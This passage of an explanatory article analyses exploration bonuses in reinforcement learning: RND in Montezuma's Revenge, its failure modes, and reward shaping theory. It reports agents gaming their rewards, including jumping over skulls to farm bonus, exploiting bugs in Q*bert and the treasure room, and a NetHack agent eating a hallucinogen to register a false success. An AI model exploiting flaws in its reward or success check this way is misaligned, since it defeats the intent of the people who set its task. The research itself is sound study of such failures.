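1. The agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 copies of the game.
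2. The software converts each new screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels. It subtracts each pixel's average so far, divides by the pixel's standard deviation, and limits the result to between −5 and 5.
3. Both networks process the resulting image x, and the bonus is the squared distance between their outputs, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
4. The software divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of bonuses varies.
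5. PPO updates the policy from the score and the bonus, and the predictor trains on a random quarter of the new screens.

The method depends on the second step. The target network can't adapt its weights to faint or low-contrast input as an ordinary network can. Without the adjustment, its output might hardly change from one screen to the next, leaving the bonus with almost no information. OpenAI reported that small details of this kind made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could pass the first level.

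The score's return stops at game over, while the bonus's return continues into the next game. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the algorithm can estimate the two parts separately and add them. This also allows two discount factors, 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus, so a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value if it comes from the score but less than 1% if it is a bonus. The policy update gives the score a weight of 2 and the bonus a weight of 1. The researchers clipped each score reward to between −1 and 1, so a key worth 100 points and a door worth 300 both count as 1.

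The discount factors came from experiments. Raising the factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 helped greatly. Raising the factor for the bonus as well made results worse, even though the higher value had improved agents trained on the bonus alone. Splitting the value estimate in two did not help by itself. When both returns stopped at game over, a single estimate worked slightly better.

### Why the room boundary stops paying

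Suppose the target network outputs a single number, 0 for the last screen of the old room and 4 for the first screen of the new one. A next-state predictor must make its prediction before the game determines which screen will follow, and its best prediction, 3, is wrong either way. RND's predictor receives the screen that did follow, so it can learn to output 0 for the old room and 4 for the new one. After enough crossings, its error falls towards zero for both screens, even if the crossing itself remains unpredictable.

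Burda and colleagues also kept the rest of the algorithm but rewarded the agent for the errors of an autoencoder, a network that compresses the current screen and then rebuilds it. This agent scored lower than the RND agent but higher than an agent with no bonus, whereas the next-state agent had scored lower than the agent with no bonus. Much of RND's advantage over next-state prediction therefore seems to come from not having to predict the next state, rather than from anything special about random networks.

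### Is RND immune to the noisy-TV problem?

OpenAI wrote that RND's design makes it "immune to the noisy-TV problem" because the screen fully determines the correct prediction, and because the predictor has the same architecture as the target network, so some setting of its weights would match the target exactly.

Both reasons concern what the predictor could eventually learn. They work well for a television with a few dozen channels, because each picture recurs and its bonus fades. But if the television shows static, the agent would never see the same picture twice, since an 84 × 84 screen has 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible pictures even if every pixel is only black or white. The bonus would fade only if the predictor learned to match the target on static in general, and it may not do so in the time available.

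Experiments have found that RND is vulnerable to random observations, but less so than next-state curiosity. The grid and maze experiments described earlier included RND, as did the noisy MountainCar test in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, where the agent could call up random readings. In the MountainCar test, RND's coverage of the possible states fell from 45.5% to 28.0%, a relative loss of 38%, compared with 86% for next-state curiosity with inverse dynamics features. The size of RND's loss is uncertain because each setting had only five runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 15 percentage points.

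Another possible cause of some of that loss is that the random readings could resemble positions the car had never reached. Training on them would lower the predictor's error for those positions in advance, so the car would get a smaller bonus for going there.

Montezuma's Revenge has no comparable supply of new images. Sticky actions affect which screen comes next, but only among screens the game can already produce. OpenAI's claim is therefore close to the truth for this game.

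### Scores and rooms

The usually cited result for RND in Montezuma's Revenge is a mean score of 8,152, but Burda and colleagues reported several results from different amounts of training. In all three cases below, the policy network had a memory of earlier screens.

| Copies of the game | Frames played | Mean score | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.6 billion | 7,570 | 17,500 in one game |
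| 128 | About 2 billion | 8,152 | – |
| 1,024 | 16 billion | 10,070 | One run with a mean of 14,415 |

All three means are well above the average human score. The best earlier agent that used neither demonstrations nor access to the emulator's memory averaged about 3,700. RND needed far more practice than a person does. At the console's 60 frames per second, 16 billion frames would take more than eight years of continuous play.

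Only one of the ten runs with 32 copies found all 24 rooms, and it passed the first level once. The researchers had left that setup running for longer than planned. According to OpenAI, all nine runs with 1,024 copies found between 20 and 22 rooms, so the larger setup was more dependable but never found all 24.

Average scores in this game also depend heavily on chance. When the researchers repeated their best setting with ten runs instead of five, the results differed greatly. They suspected that a few early choices, such as whether an agent leaves the first room to the left or to the right, strongly affect its later performance. Code differences between the two sets of runs may also have contributed. A thousand-point gap between two methods with a handful of runs each is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

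### Which moments earned a bonus

Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over the game in which an agent first picked up the torch, and matched 16 numbered spikes to events. Twelve spikes involved a lost life or a narrow escape from an enemy, and three came from difficult obstacles. The only labelled pick-ups came at the end, around the torch. The agent had also collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet on the way, but it had presumably taken those many times before. A key always lies in the same place, so the screens around it soon become familiar. A moving enemy and a moving agent can meet in many more arrangements, which may be why enemies kept producing a bonus after keys had stopped.

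The plot covers one game, which the researchers chose because something new happened in it. It shows what could still earn a bonus late in training, but not how much of the agent's total bonus came from danger.

### Dancing with skulls

While watching trained agents, Burda and colleagues noticed a habit they called "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had earned all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

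The separate returns for score and bonus can explain why this started only after the points had run out. Suppose the next points are 400 steps away. With the score's weight of 2 and discount factor of 0.999, they are worth about 1.34 now. Suppose also that a jump over the skull takes 20 steps and ends the game 2% of the time. The delay and risk together reduce that value by about 0.05, more than a bonus of 0.03 would add. Once the agent predicts no more points, the jump doesn't reduce the score return, so the same bonus is enough to favor jumping. Dying also reduces the bonus return only a little, because that return continues into the next game.

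To explain why skulls and lasers earn the agent more reward than other things, the researchers suggested that dangerous states might be rare in its past experience because they are hard to reach. An agent can stand on a safe ledge indefinitely, but most early visits to a skull end within a few steps. The predictor would then have been trained on many images of the ledge and few of the skull.

Rarity explains why the bonus is high at first, but not why an agent keeps jumping over the same skull. Repeated jumps give the predictor thousands of images of that situation, so the bonus should shrink. The habit could persist if the predictor needs a long time to learn all the arrangements of agent and skull. The scaling of the bonus may also enlarge the small prediction errors that remain, as it may have done for the next-state agent at the room boundary.

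Agents may instead stay near the hazards for their visual variety, not because they are dangerous. Skulls roll along the floor, laser gates switch on and off, and the bridges vanish and return, all of which change the picture. A harmless moving object might have attracted the agents just as much.

The researchers reported what they saw and offered their explanation as a possibility, but gave no rate of contact, no number of agents that behaved this way and no comparison with safe objects. The most direct test would be to add many saved images of the agent beside skulls and lasers to the predictor's training data. If rarity is the cause, the bonus and the number of jumps per thousand steps should both fall. To separate the effect of danger from that of variety, an experimenter could alter the game so that the skull moves as before but can't kill. Agents could then stay beside it from the start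 of training, so its bonus should fade sooner if rarity is what matters.

The dance is an exploit for an agent trained on score plus bonus, because it earns bonus reward without gaining points or reaching new rooms. The agent probably misses few of the points it has already learned to collect. The larger loss would be time it could have spent looking for something new.

### Too little reason to save a key

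RND also gives too small a bonus for some useful behaviour, such as saving keys. To complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must save two of the four keys for the last two of the six doors. Each key works only once, so the agent can open at most two of the other four doors. Those doors are easier to find, and opening them earns points immediately.

The training reward discourages this plan. Suppose one door is 50 steps away and one of the final doors is 2,000 steps away. With clipping and the weight of 2, opening the near door is worth 2 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 1.90, and saving the key for the far one is worth 2 × 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27. The agent loses about 1.6 by saving one key, and it has to save two. The novelty bonus for the final room can't make up the difference, because at a discount factor of 0.99 a bonus 2,000 steps away keeps only about two-billionths of its value. At least early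 in training, the near door also leads to a new room, so the bonus favours using the key there too.

An earlier bonus could help, such as one for carrying an unusual number of keys. The game displays the keys the agent holds, but they occupy a small part of the screen. RND computes its bonus from the whole image, so an extra key in a familiar room may increase the bonus very little.

The screen also doesn't show which doors the agent has opened or where it got its keys. Burda and colleagues expected a policy network with memory to help with this. When the discount factor for the game score was 0.99, that network did worse than one without memory, but at 0.999 it did better at every scale they tested.

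"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" concludes that the bonus handles *local exploration*, such as whether to touch or avoid a nearby object, but not *global exploration*, which needs coordinated decisions over a long time. The agents found the key-saving strategy only rarely and by luck, which is consistent with the best of ten long runs completing a single level.

### Bonuses that run out

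Every RND bonus is temporary, so when an agent enters a new room, the policy must learn the way there before the predictor learns what the room looks like. Burda and colleagues described these short-lived rewards as stepping stones to nearby new states. Running more copies of the game lets the policy learn faster, but training the predictor on all the extra screens would also make the bonus fade faster. When the researchers used 1,024 copies, they therefore trained the predictor on only about 3% of the screens, so the bonus faded at the same rate per update as with fewer copies.

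In the 2019 paper that introduced the Go-Explore algorithm, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues described what can go wrong when the bonus along a route runs out before the policy has reliably learned the route. They named the problem *detachment*. For example, an agent might start between two large mazes. It explores part of the left maze, using up the bonus there, then wanders into the right one and keeps finding new places. By the time it has finished the right maze, its policy has changed and no longer leads to the furthest point it reached on the left. The rest of the left maze would still earn a bonus, but the agent has no reward to guide it there because it has already used up the bonus along the way.

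Go-Explore avoids this by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns to it directly and explores from there, so it doesn't need bonuses along the way to lead it back.

OpenAI observed that curiosity led its RND agent to new rooms and ways of scoring, and that the game's points drew it back to those rooms later in training. Only routes with points along them therefore remain worth following after their novelty has gone.

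An agent may also fail to follow a bonus because its network has become worse at learning. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, while developing an exploration method called DEVOTE. In a U-shaped maze without any task reward, a growing share of their network's units became almost inactive during training, and exploration eventually stalled. Mixing fresh random weights into the network at regular intervals kept it learning, and the agent covered much more of the maze. This was DEVOTE's network, not RND's, but RND's policy also has to follow a reward that keeps moving. A stalled RND agent might therefore have lost its way back to the unexplored area, as Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, or lost the ability to learn the way. Retraining a fresh policy on the same bonuses might distinguish these explanations,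 but a map of the remaining bonuses would not.

DEVOTE's measure of novelty has almost the same form as RND's. One network learns to cancel the output of a fixed random network, and the remainder counts as novelty. Another network estimates how much novelty the agent can reach later, as RND's separate value estimate for the bonus does. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared both methods without task rewards, using the same underlying learning algorithm and five runs each. RND explored better than that algorithm alone in DeepSea, a grid with 2,500 states, and in Cheetah, a simulated running animal, but it failed in a spiral maze, where the unexplored part keeps moving further along a winding path. DEVOTE did well in all three environments.

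These results show that RND can fail without noise or danger to distract the agent. The study included no Atari games, and its agents received numbers such as positions and speeds instead of images, so it doesn't show how DEVOTE would do in Montezuma's Revenge.

### What the error measures

Burda and colleagues suggested a link between RND's error and *ensembles*, groups of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the networks disagree, they have probably seen too little data. Years later, Zanger, Wu and colleagues proved a version of this link for infinitely wide networks in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026). If the predictor and target have K outputs, half of their average squared error follows the same probability distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks.

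The theorem supports the argument about the room boundary. In this setting, the variance depends on the inputs the networks have trained on, not on their target outputs, so the calculation doesn't include how likely one screen is to follow another. But the theorem assumes a fixed dataset and completed training, while a curious agent collects different data as its policy changes, and its predictor never finishes training.

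Equivalence to an ensemble also doesn't make RND's prediction error a reliable guide to novelty. The predictor might learn to imitate the target everywhere, including on images it had never seen. Burda and colleagues answered this objection with handwritten digits when they introduced RND. A predictor trained on many zeros and a few examples of another digit made large errors on new images of that digit, and the errors shrank with more training examples of it.

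*Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that RND doesn't always give high errors to inputs far from its training data. When RND was trained on points arranged in a ring, its errors were as low in the empty middle, far from all the training data, as on the ring itself. An agent using this error as a bonus would have little incentive to explore the middle.

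Their explanation divides the target network's output into patterns, some of which the predictor learns easily and others with difficulty. In their idealised analysis, the error left in pattern i is proportional to

(λ / (λᵢ + λ))² × qᵢ,

where λᵢ is large for patterns the predictor learns easily, qᵢ is the amount of the target's variation that lies in the pattern, and λ is a small constant. Take λ = 1, an easy pattern with λᵢ = 99 and a hard one with λᵢ = 1. If 99% of the target's variation lies in the easy pattern, the remaining error is about 0.003. If the variation is split equally, the error is about 0.125, nearly 50 times larger. Ordinary RND uses similar architectures for both networks, so the target varies mostly in ways that the predictor finds easy. The predictor then extrapolates correctly to places the agent has never visited, and the bonus there disappears.

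The proposed fix replaces the target network with random cosine waves. The bandwidth, α, controls how far apart two inputs must be before the target's outputs for them become unrelated. Over five runs on Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this target kept improving after PPO, ordinary RND and another RND variant had levelled off. The researchers tuned α and the bonus weight for individual tasks, so a user with a new game would first have to find suitable values.

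Diaz-Bone and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by experiment. In a simple curve-fitting task, both a ten-member ensemble and a model with ordinary random networks became overconfident in the gaps between groups of data points. Using random cosine waves again preserved the uncertainty. Two papers within a few months traced a weakness of RND-like methods to the choice of random function, which earlier users had mostly not changed.

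This repair makes the noisy-TV problem harder to avoid. Jeong and colleagues calculated how closely the new target's outputs agree for two views of the same situation that differ only in random noise. With q noisy inputs of standard deviation σ, the expected correlation is

(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2).

For ten noisy inputs and α equal to σ, the correlation is 0.004, so the same place counts as almost entirely new on every visit. With α ten times larger than σ, the correlation is 0.91 and the noise hardly matters, but the target may also smooth over real differences between places. One suggestion is to use separate bandwidths for noise and for useful information, which requires someone to know which inputs are noisy and which are useful.

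### Where scores on the game stand now

The highest scores in Montezuma's Revenge come from methods that can save a position and return to it. In 2019, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without built-in knowledge of the game and more than 650,000 with it. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) broke the record for methods without such knowledge by a wide margin.

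This method still uses RND's error, but no policy trains on it. A group of simulated players, 32 in some experiments, starts from the same position, and each presses random buttons for 3 to 20 steps. The algorithm then picks the surviving player with the most points as the winner, breaking ties in favor of the player whose screen has the highest RND error. Players that died restart from the winner's position, or from an earlier saved position if all of them died. In a second phase, an ordinary agent learns to play the best routes, starting near the end of each one and gradually moving the starting point back towards the beginning.

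Mhammedi and Cohan report that this search needs about a tenth of the play that standard curiosity methods need. That suggests RND's error is a better measure of novelty than the results of RND agents indicate, and that much of the difficulty lies in training a policy on a reward that keeps fading. A player beside a skull may still win a tie, but the search presses buttons at random, so it can't develop a habit of jumping over the skull. The rule for picking winners doesn't by itself solve the problem of saving keys, because a player that has just used a key on a nearby door has more points than one that is saving it.

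Agents that have to play each game from the beginning remain much weaker. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) introduced an agent called Wayfarer that learns *options*, courses of action that last many steps, such as descending a ladder or crossing a room. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions with single actions but only a handful with options. Wayfarer relied on options mainly when a room was new to it, and went back to single actions as the room became familiar.

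Wayfarer scored highest in Montezuma's Revenge among the four agents compared, but no higher than the human reference. If that reference is the usual average of about 4,750, RND's 2018 score of 8,152 is still well ahead of Wayfarer's. But Wayfarer learned from a single copy of the game and 200 million frames, about a tenth as many as the RND agent.

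## Game and emulator bugs: what curious agents triggered and what score-seeking agents exploited

In two-player Pong, curiosity-only agents kept the ball in play for so long that the game stopped working properly. Other agents have found stranger bugs, some of which gave enormous scores, but most of those agents had no curiosity bonus. These cases are easy to confuse if a description of the bug leaves out what the agent was rewarded for.

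| Game | Reward or selection rule | What the agent ran into |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player Pong | Next-state prediction error only | Changing colours and dead controls |
| Q*bert | Game score | Nearly a million points without reaching the next level |
| Montezuma's Revenge, learning from a demonstration | Game score | A key that comes back |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore | Rarely visited places and higher scores | A treasure room with endless gems |
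| NetHack | Task reward plus a language model's judgement of progress | A hallucination that counted as success |

### The Pong game that changed colour

Burda and colleagues plotted the average length of the two-player games, which rose during training and then jumped abruptly. They explained that after a certain number of steps, the Pong emulator starts cycling randomly through background colours and stops responding to the agent's actions, which "crashes the policy".

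They didn't explain the crash further, but there are several plausible reasons. The agents saw the game in greyscale, so the background would have kept changing brightness, unlike anything the network had trained on. While the controls didn't work, every action earned the same bonus, so training no longer reinforced good play. A burst of large prediction errors would also have raised the running estimate that divides the bonus, so ordinary bounces would have earned less.

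The Pong agents may have triggered a deliberate feature of the game rather than an emulator bug. Many Atari 2600 games change colour after a long idle period to stop a still picture from burning into the television screen, and people rarely see this in the middle of a match.

Either way, the colours could easily have raised the agents' reward. Random colour changes are as unpredictable as television static, so the agents could collect the curiosity bonus without playing.

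This would be an exploit only if training also reinforced long rallies because they led to the colours, which is much less likely. If the changing colours earn a reward of 1 at every step, they are worth about 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, against about 4.5 for the endless rally in the earlier Pong example. But 500 steps before the colours start, the prospect of reaching them adds only about 0.6 to the value of playing on, and 1,000 steps before, it adds less than 0.01. The agents also saw only the last four screens, which don't show how long a game has lasted, so they couldn't tell that the change was near.

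The agents had to learn to keep long rallies going before they could see the colours, so the colours can't explain why they learned to do it. The failure therefore looks like an accidental result of behaviour they had learned for other reasons. An experimenter could test whether the colours played any part by stopping every game just before the limit and checking whether rallies still lengthened in the same way.

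### A million points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games at the University of Freiburg. They used an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that improves a network by trial and selection:

1. The program makes 798 copies of the current network and adds small random changes to each copy's weights.
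2. Each copy plays one game, and the program ranks the copies by score.
3. A weighted average of the 50 best copies becomes the new network.

This procedure does not reward novelty or surprise. The scores are unclipped, but only their order matters. The best copy contributes about 8% of the average under the paper's formula, whether it wins by ten points or a million. A lucky discovery therefore survives only if later copies can repeat it.

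One Q*bert agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the agent gained close to a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues called this an in-game bug and said they didn't know what caused it.

The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably. In 22 of 30 test games, the same network got a low score after a slightly different start. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points, about what eight scores near a million would contribute to a 30-game average. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

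Another Q*bert agent found a way to keep scoring without a bug. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated the trick. This is much clearer evidence of deliberate death than anything reported about curious agents, and this agent was rewarded for its game score. It could learn the trick because each training episode continued after a lost life, which was meant to let agents learn strategies spanning several lives.

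### A returning key and a cursed treasure room

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, also trained their agent on the score alone. They recorded one game worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. As in the second phase of Mhammedi and Cohan's method, training began near the end of the recording and worked backwards. The program moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched or beat the recorded score from that point on.

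The trained agent scored 74,500, partly by picking up more diamonds than its teachers had. At one point, a key reappeared after enough time had passed, and the agent used it to take a different route from the demonstration. Salimans and Chen described this as "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". On that description, it is hard to call this a bug or an exploit, because the agent was pursuing the score its trainers wanted, using a rule of the game they hadn't noticed. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a blog post about the same agent, lists the ability to find solutions the demonstrator hadn't considered as an advantage of training on score instead of imitation.

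The treasure room at the end of each level has a bug that players call the treasure room curse. Normally the player has a short time to collect gems before dropping through the floor to the next level. According to Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge*, a page of tips for players, someone who keeps pushing against the right side of the room until the music stops won't fall. They can then collect treasure without limit, but can never leave.

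Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the places it has reached, found the curse on its own. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports 100 runs of the search without built-in knowledge of the game. The search completed the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used the curse.

The search phase trained no network and had no curiosity reward. It chose a place from the archive, favouring those it had rarely visited or chosen, and took up to 100 random actions from there. This preference resembles a visit-count bonus and helped the search reach the treasure room. The score probably kept it there, because whenever the search found a higher-scoring route to a known place, it replaced the old route and reset its count of how often it had chosen that place. In the cursed room, each gem adds 1,000 points while the screen otherwise looks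 much the same, so the count would keep resetting and the search would keep favouring that place.

Before training their final agents, Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes by discarding every route that ended on a lower level than the highest one its run had reached. This simple filter was enough because the curse prevents any further progress. The trained agents' average of about 43,000 points therefore doesn't depend on the bug.

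A second version of Go-Explore received extra information, including the level number. It gave places one level behind the furthest level reached a tenth of the usual weight, and places two levels behind a hundredth. None of its highest-scoring routes used the curse. The best run of an agent trained on these routes scored 18,003,200 points over the equivalent of 28.7 hours of play, the largest Montezuma's Revenge score in the study. The agent earned these points by completing 1,441 levels, at about 12,500 points each, which it couldn't have done while stuck in a treasure room. The fault mostly affected the version that didn't receive the level number.

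Agents without curiosity also find bugs outside Atari. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players rewarded only for hiding or for finding the other team. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let agents push themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't reach them.

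### Hallucinating success in NetHack

An exploration bonus that wasn't based on prediction error helped an agent reach a bug in NetHack. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked the language model Llama 2 which message in each pair suggested more progress. They trained another network to turn these preferences into a reward. During training, they divided the reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, so a third appearance earned 1/27 as much as the first.

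In the hardest task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. It received a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle and nothing for getting closer. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress, nor did agents with an added bonus from RND or two newer novelty methods. With Motif's bonus added to the task reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games (Dharna and colleagues report 40%).

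When the researchers watched the agent play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it. If the agent survived for long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The software checked only what the neighbouring character looked like, so it recorded a success.

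The fault was in the task reward, which rewarded agents for reaching a false Oracle, while the bonus gave them the skill to reach it. Klissarov and colleagues named this *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to bad behaviour when added together. The bonus alone seems to have encouraged more ordinary play. In a separate test, agents trained on the game score killed their own pet 99% of the time, because this raised their score, while agents trained on Motif's bonus did so 33% of the time.

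According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that the bonus made the agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. This is plausible, since an agent that dies early has little chance of meeting a yellow mold, let alone learning what happens after eating one. The other agents' failure to find the trick doesn't show that their rewards were safer, because they may never have got far enough in the game to discover it.

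Better exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without much changing their meaning, the new agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The researchers had also altered the game's controls so that agents could eat items they were carrying, which the standard version mostly prevented. The agent may not have needed this change to perform the trick, but the change makes comparisons with earlier NetHack agents less reliable.

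The fix was to count a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Motif's agent still found the Oracle under this rule, but less often.

### Looking for bugs on purpose

An agent that wanders into broken parts of a game is useful to developers, who want to find faults before players do. *Go-Explore* notes that discoveries like the one in the treasure room could be commercially valuable for debugging. Its rate of 51 runs out of 57 is impressive, although players already knew about the curse and the search gained points by continuing to use it.

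*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a group of agents rewarded for seeking novel interactions in a complex 3D environment, with the aim of testing as much of it as possible. The useful result is the record of what happened during training, which can include crashes and sudden drops in frame rate, rather than a high score or a good final policy. Human testers can then spend their time on how the game plays instead of looking for routine glitches.

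A bonus that fades suits testing, because a tester should move on after checking an area thoroughly. Flickering scenery could still hold a prediction-error agent in one place and leave the rest of the map untested, which is the noisy-TV problem.

A developer may also want to check a particular part of the game. *CCPT* (2022) combines curiosity with imitation learning for this purpose. A person demonstrates a route, and the agents learn to follow it while exploring nearby. The developer can adjust the balance between heading for the target and exploring. The system saves what the agents do during training and later passes it through the same curiosity module, so the novelty measure helps select which behaviour to examine as well as where the agents go. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025) extends the approach to multi-agent learning.

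An agent that covers more of a game doesn't necessarily find more bugs. If it walks through a wall that should be solid, the fault goes unrecorded unless the developer has written a check for it. To credit curiosity with the bugs found, a study would have to give random, scripted and curious testers the same playing time and the same checks, then compare the number of distinct faults each group found.

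### Does curiosity itself lead agents to bugs?

Curiosity could lead agents to bugs in two ways. It might take them to unusual situations where faults are more common, or it might reward them for the fault itself, because a glitching screen is hard to predict. Pong offers almost no support for the second. Its support for the first is weak, because any agent that kept the ball in play long enough should have reached the same limit. The cooperative players trained by Tampuu and colleagues averaged hundreds of bounces per point with no curiosity bonus.

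The NetHack result is stronger evidence that a bonus can lead agents to a bug, because agents without the bonus didn't find the trick. But agents trained with RND, which is much closer to ordinary curiosity, didn't find it either, and a change of wording was enough to make the trick disappear.

The type of reward should also affect which faults an agent keeps using. In the cursed treasure room, a score-seeking agent can earn 1,000 points per gem for as long as it stays. The gems would soon stop being novel to a curiosity-only agent, but by then it would be unable to leave. Pong's changing colours would give a next-state agent a lasting bonus but a score-seeking agent no reward.

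An experimenter could test this by putting both kinds of fault into one game and training separate agents on the score, curiosity, both, or a constant reward for staying alive. The experimenter would measure how well an agent explores by how soon it first triggers a fault, and judge whether it has learned to exploit the fault by how often it goes back. The evidence that curiosity makes agents exploit bugs is weak so far, because the best-documented exploits all depended on a score or a task reward.

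## Why the bonus can change the best policy, and methods meant to prevent it

Training with a curiosity bonus maximises the sum of the score and the bonus, so the policy with the highest total may score poorly. This problem was known long before curiosity-driven Atari agents. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a bicycle-riding agent that received extra reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the extra reward on every lap without reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them.

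### Extra rewards that cancel out

Their method, potential-based shaping, starts with a function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be higher closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving towards the goal earns a reward and moving away costs one. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

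[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each term in the sum cancels part of the next, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change the state it starts from, so the extra reward adds the same total to every policy and doesn't change which policies are best.

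Suppose the bicycle circles between a state with potential 0 and a state with potential 1, and γ is 0.99. Moving closer to the goal gives a bonus of 0.99. Moving back gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later, so the discounted bonuses from a full circle add up to zero.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change to the rewards, other than rescaling them or adding a potential-based bonus, can make a worse policy the best one unless more is known about the environment. A bonus without the potential-based form may be harmless in a particular game, but no general theorem guarantees this.

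### Why a loop can pay

The bonus is a squared prediction error, so it is never negative, and the agent keeps the bonus it has collected when it returns to an earlier state. The agent can therefore collect more reward by repeating a loop for as long as the bonus lasts.

The settings that Burda and colleagues chose for RND show how large the profit can be, with a weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus, against 2 and 0.999 for the score. Suppose that a loop pays a bonus of 0.05 per step and that this never fades. Staying in the loop forever is then worth

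0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5.

Suppose also that the agent could instead earn one score reward 100 steps away, with no bonus on the way there. That is worth

2 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.81.

The loop is worth almost three times as much. It remains the better choice until its reward falls to about 0.018 per step, when both options are worth 1.81.

The agent could also stay in the loop for a while and collect the points afterwards. Waiting one step reduces the value of the points by only a thousandth, or about 0.0018, so the agent gains by waiting whenever the loop gives a bonus larger than that. With a bonus of 0.05 per step, the best plan is to loop for about 370 steps and then go for the points, for a total value of about 6.1. But if the bonus still hasn't faded after 370 steps, the best plan is again to loop for about 370 steps first. So an agent with two discount factors can keep postponing a reward even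 though its best plan always includes collecting it.

RND's bonus usually fades as the predictor learns. Once the bonus is gone in every state, only the score matters, and the policies that were best without the bonus are best again. But the agent may no longer be able to find them, because training has reinforced the loop. Suppose reaching the points takes 100 correct actions in a row, and the agent now chooses the correct action 90% of the time. It will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. Until it does, it gets no reward from either the score or the bonus, so it has nothing to learn from.

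### Why the 1999 theorem doesn't cover ICM or RND

In Ng and colleagues' theorem, the potential depends only on the state, so moving from one screen to another always earns the same extra reward. With ICM or RND, the reward for the same move depends on how much the predictor has learned, and therefore on the agent's training history. Devlin and Kudenko relaxed the theorem in 2012 to allow potentials that change over time, but someone still had to supply the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another approach, which counts the agent's knowledge as part of the state, so that a bonus that depends on what the agent has learned becomes an ordinary function of this larger state.

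The other obstacle is that games end. The original proof covers tasks that continue forever or always finish in the same final state. If a game can end in different places, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent is when it ends. For example, if a distant room has a potential of 10 and the game ends there after 50 steps, the agent keeps about 6 more reward than if it had ended in a room with a potential of zero, which gives it an incentive to die in the distant room. Grzes solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, so that the last step cancels the leftover term.

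### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to do this for curiosity bonuses without designing a potential by hand. They called it Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t, and let Uₜ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the game. By definition,

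Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁.

This is already the potential-based form, with −Uₜ as the potential. The training system doesn't need to know Uₜ in advance, because all it has to pay out is Fₜ. Only the end of the game needs changing. PBIM pays the ordinary bonus at every step except the last, where it subtracts all the earlier bonuses, each enlarged to make up for discounting:

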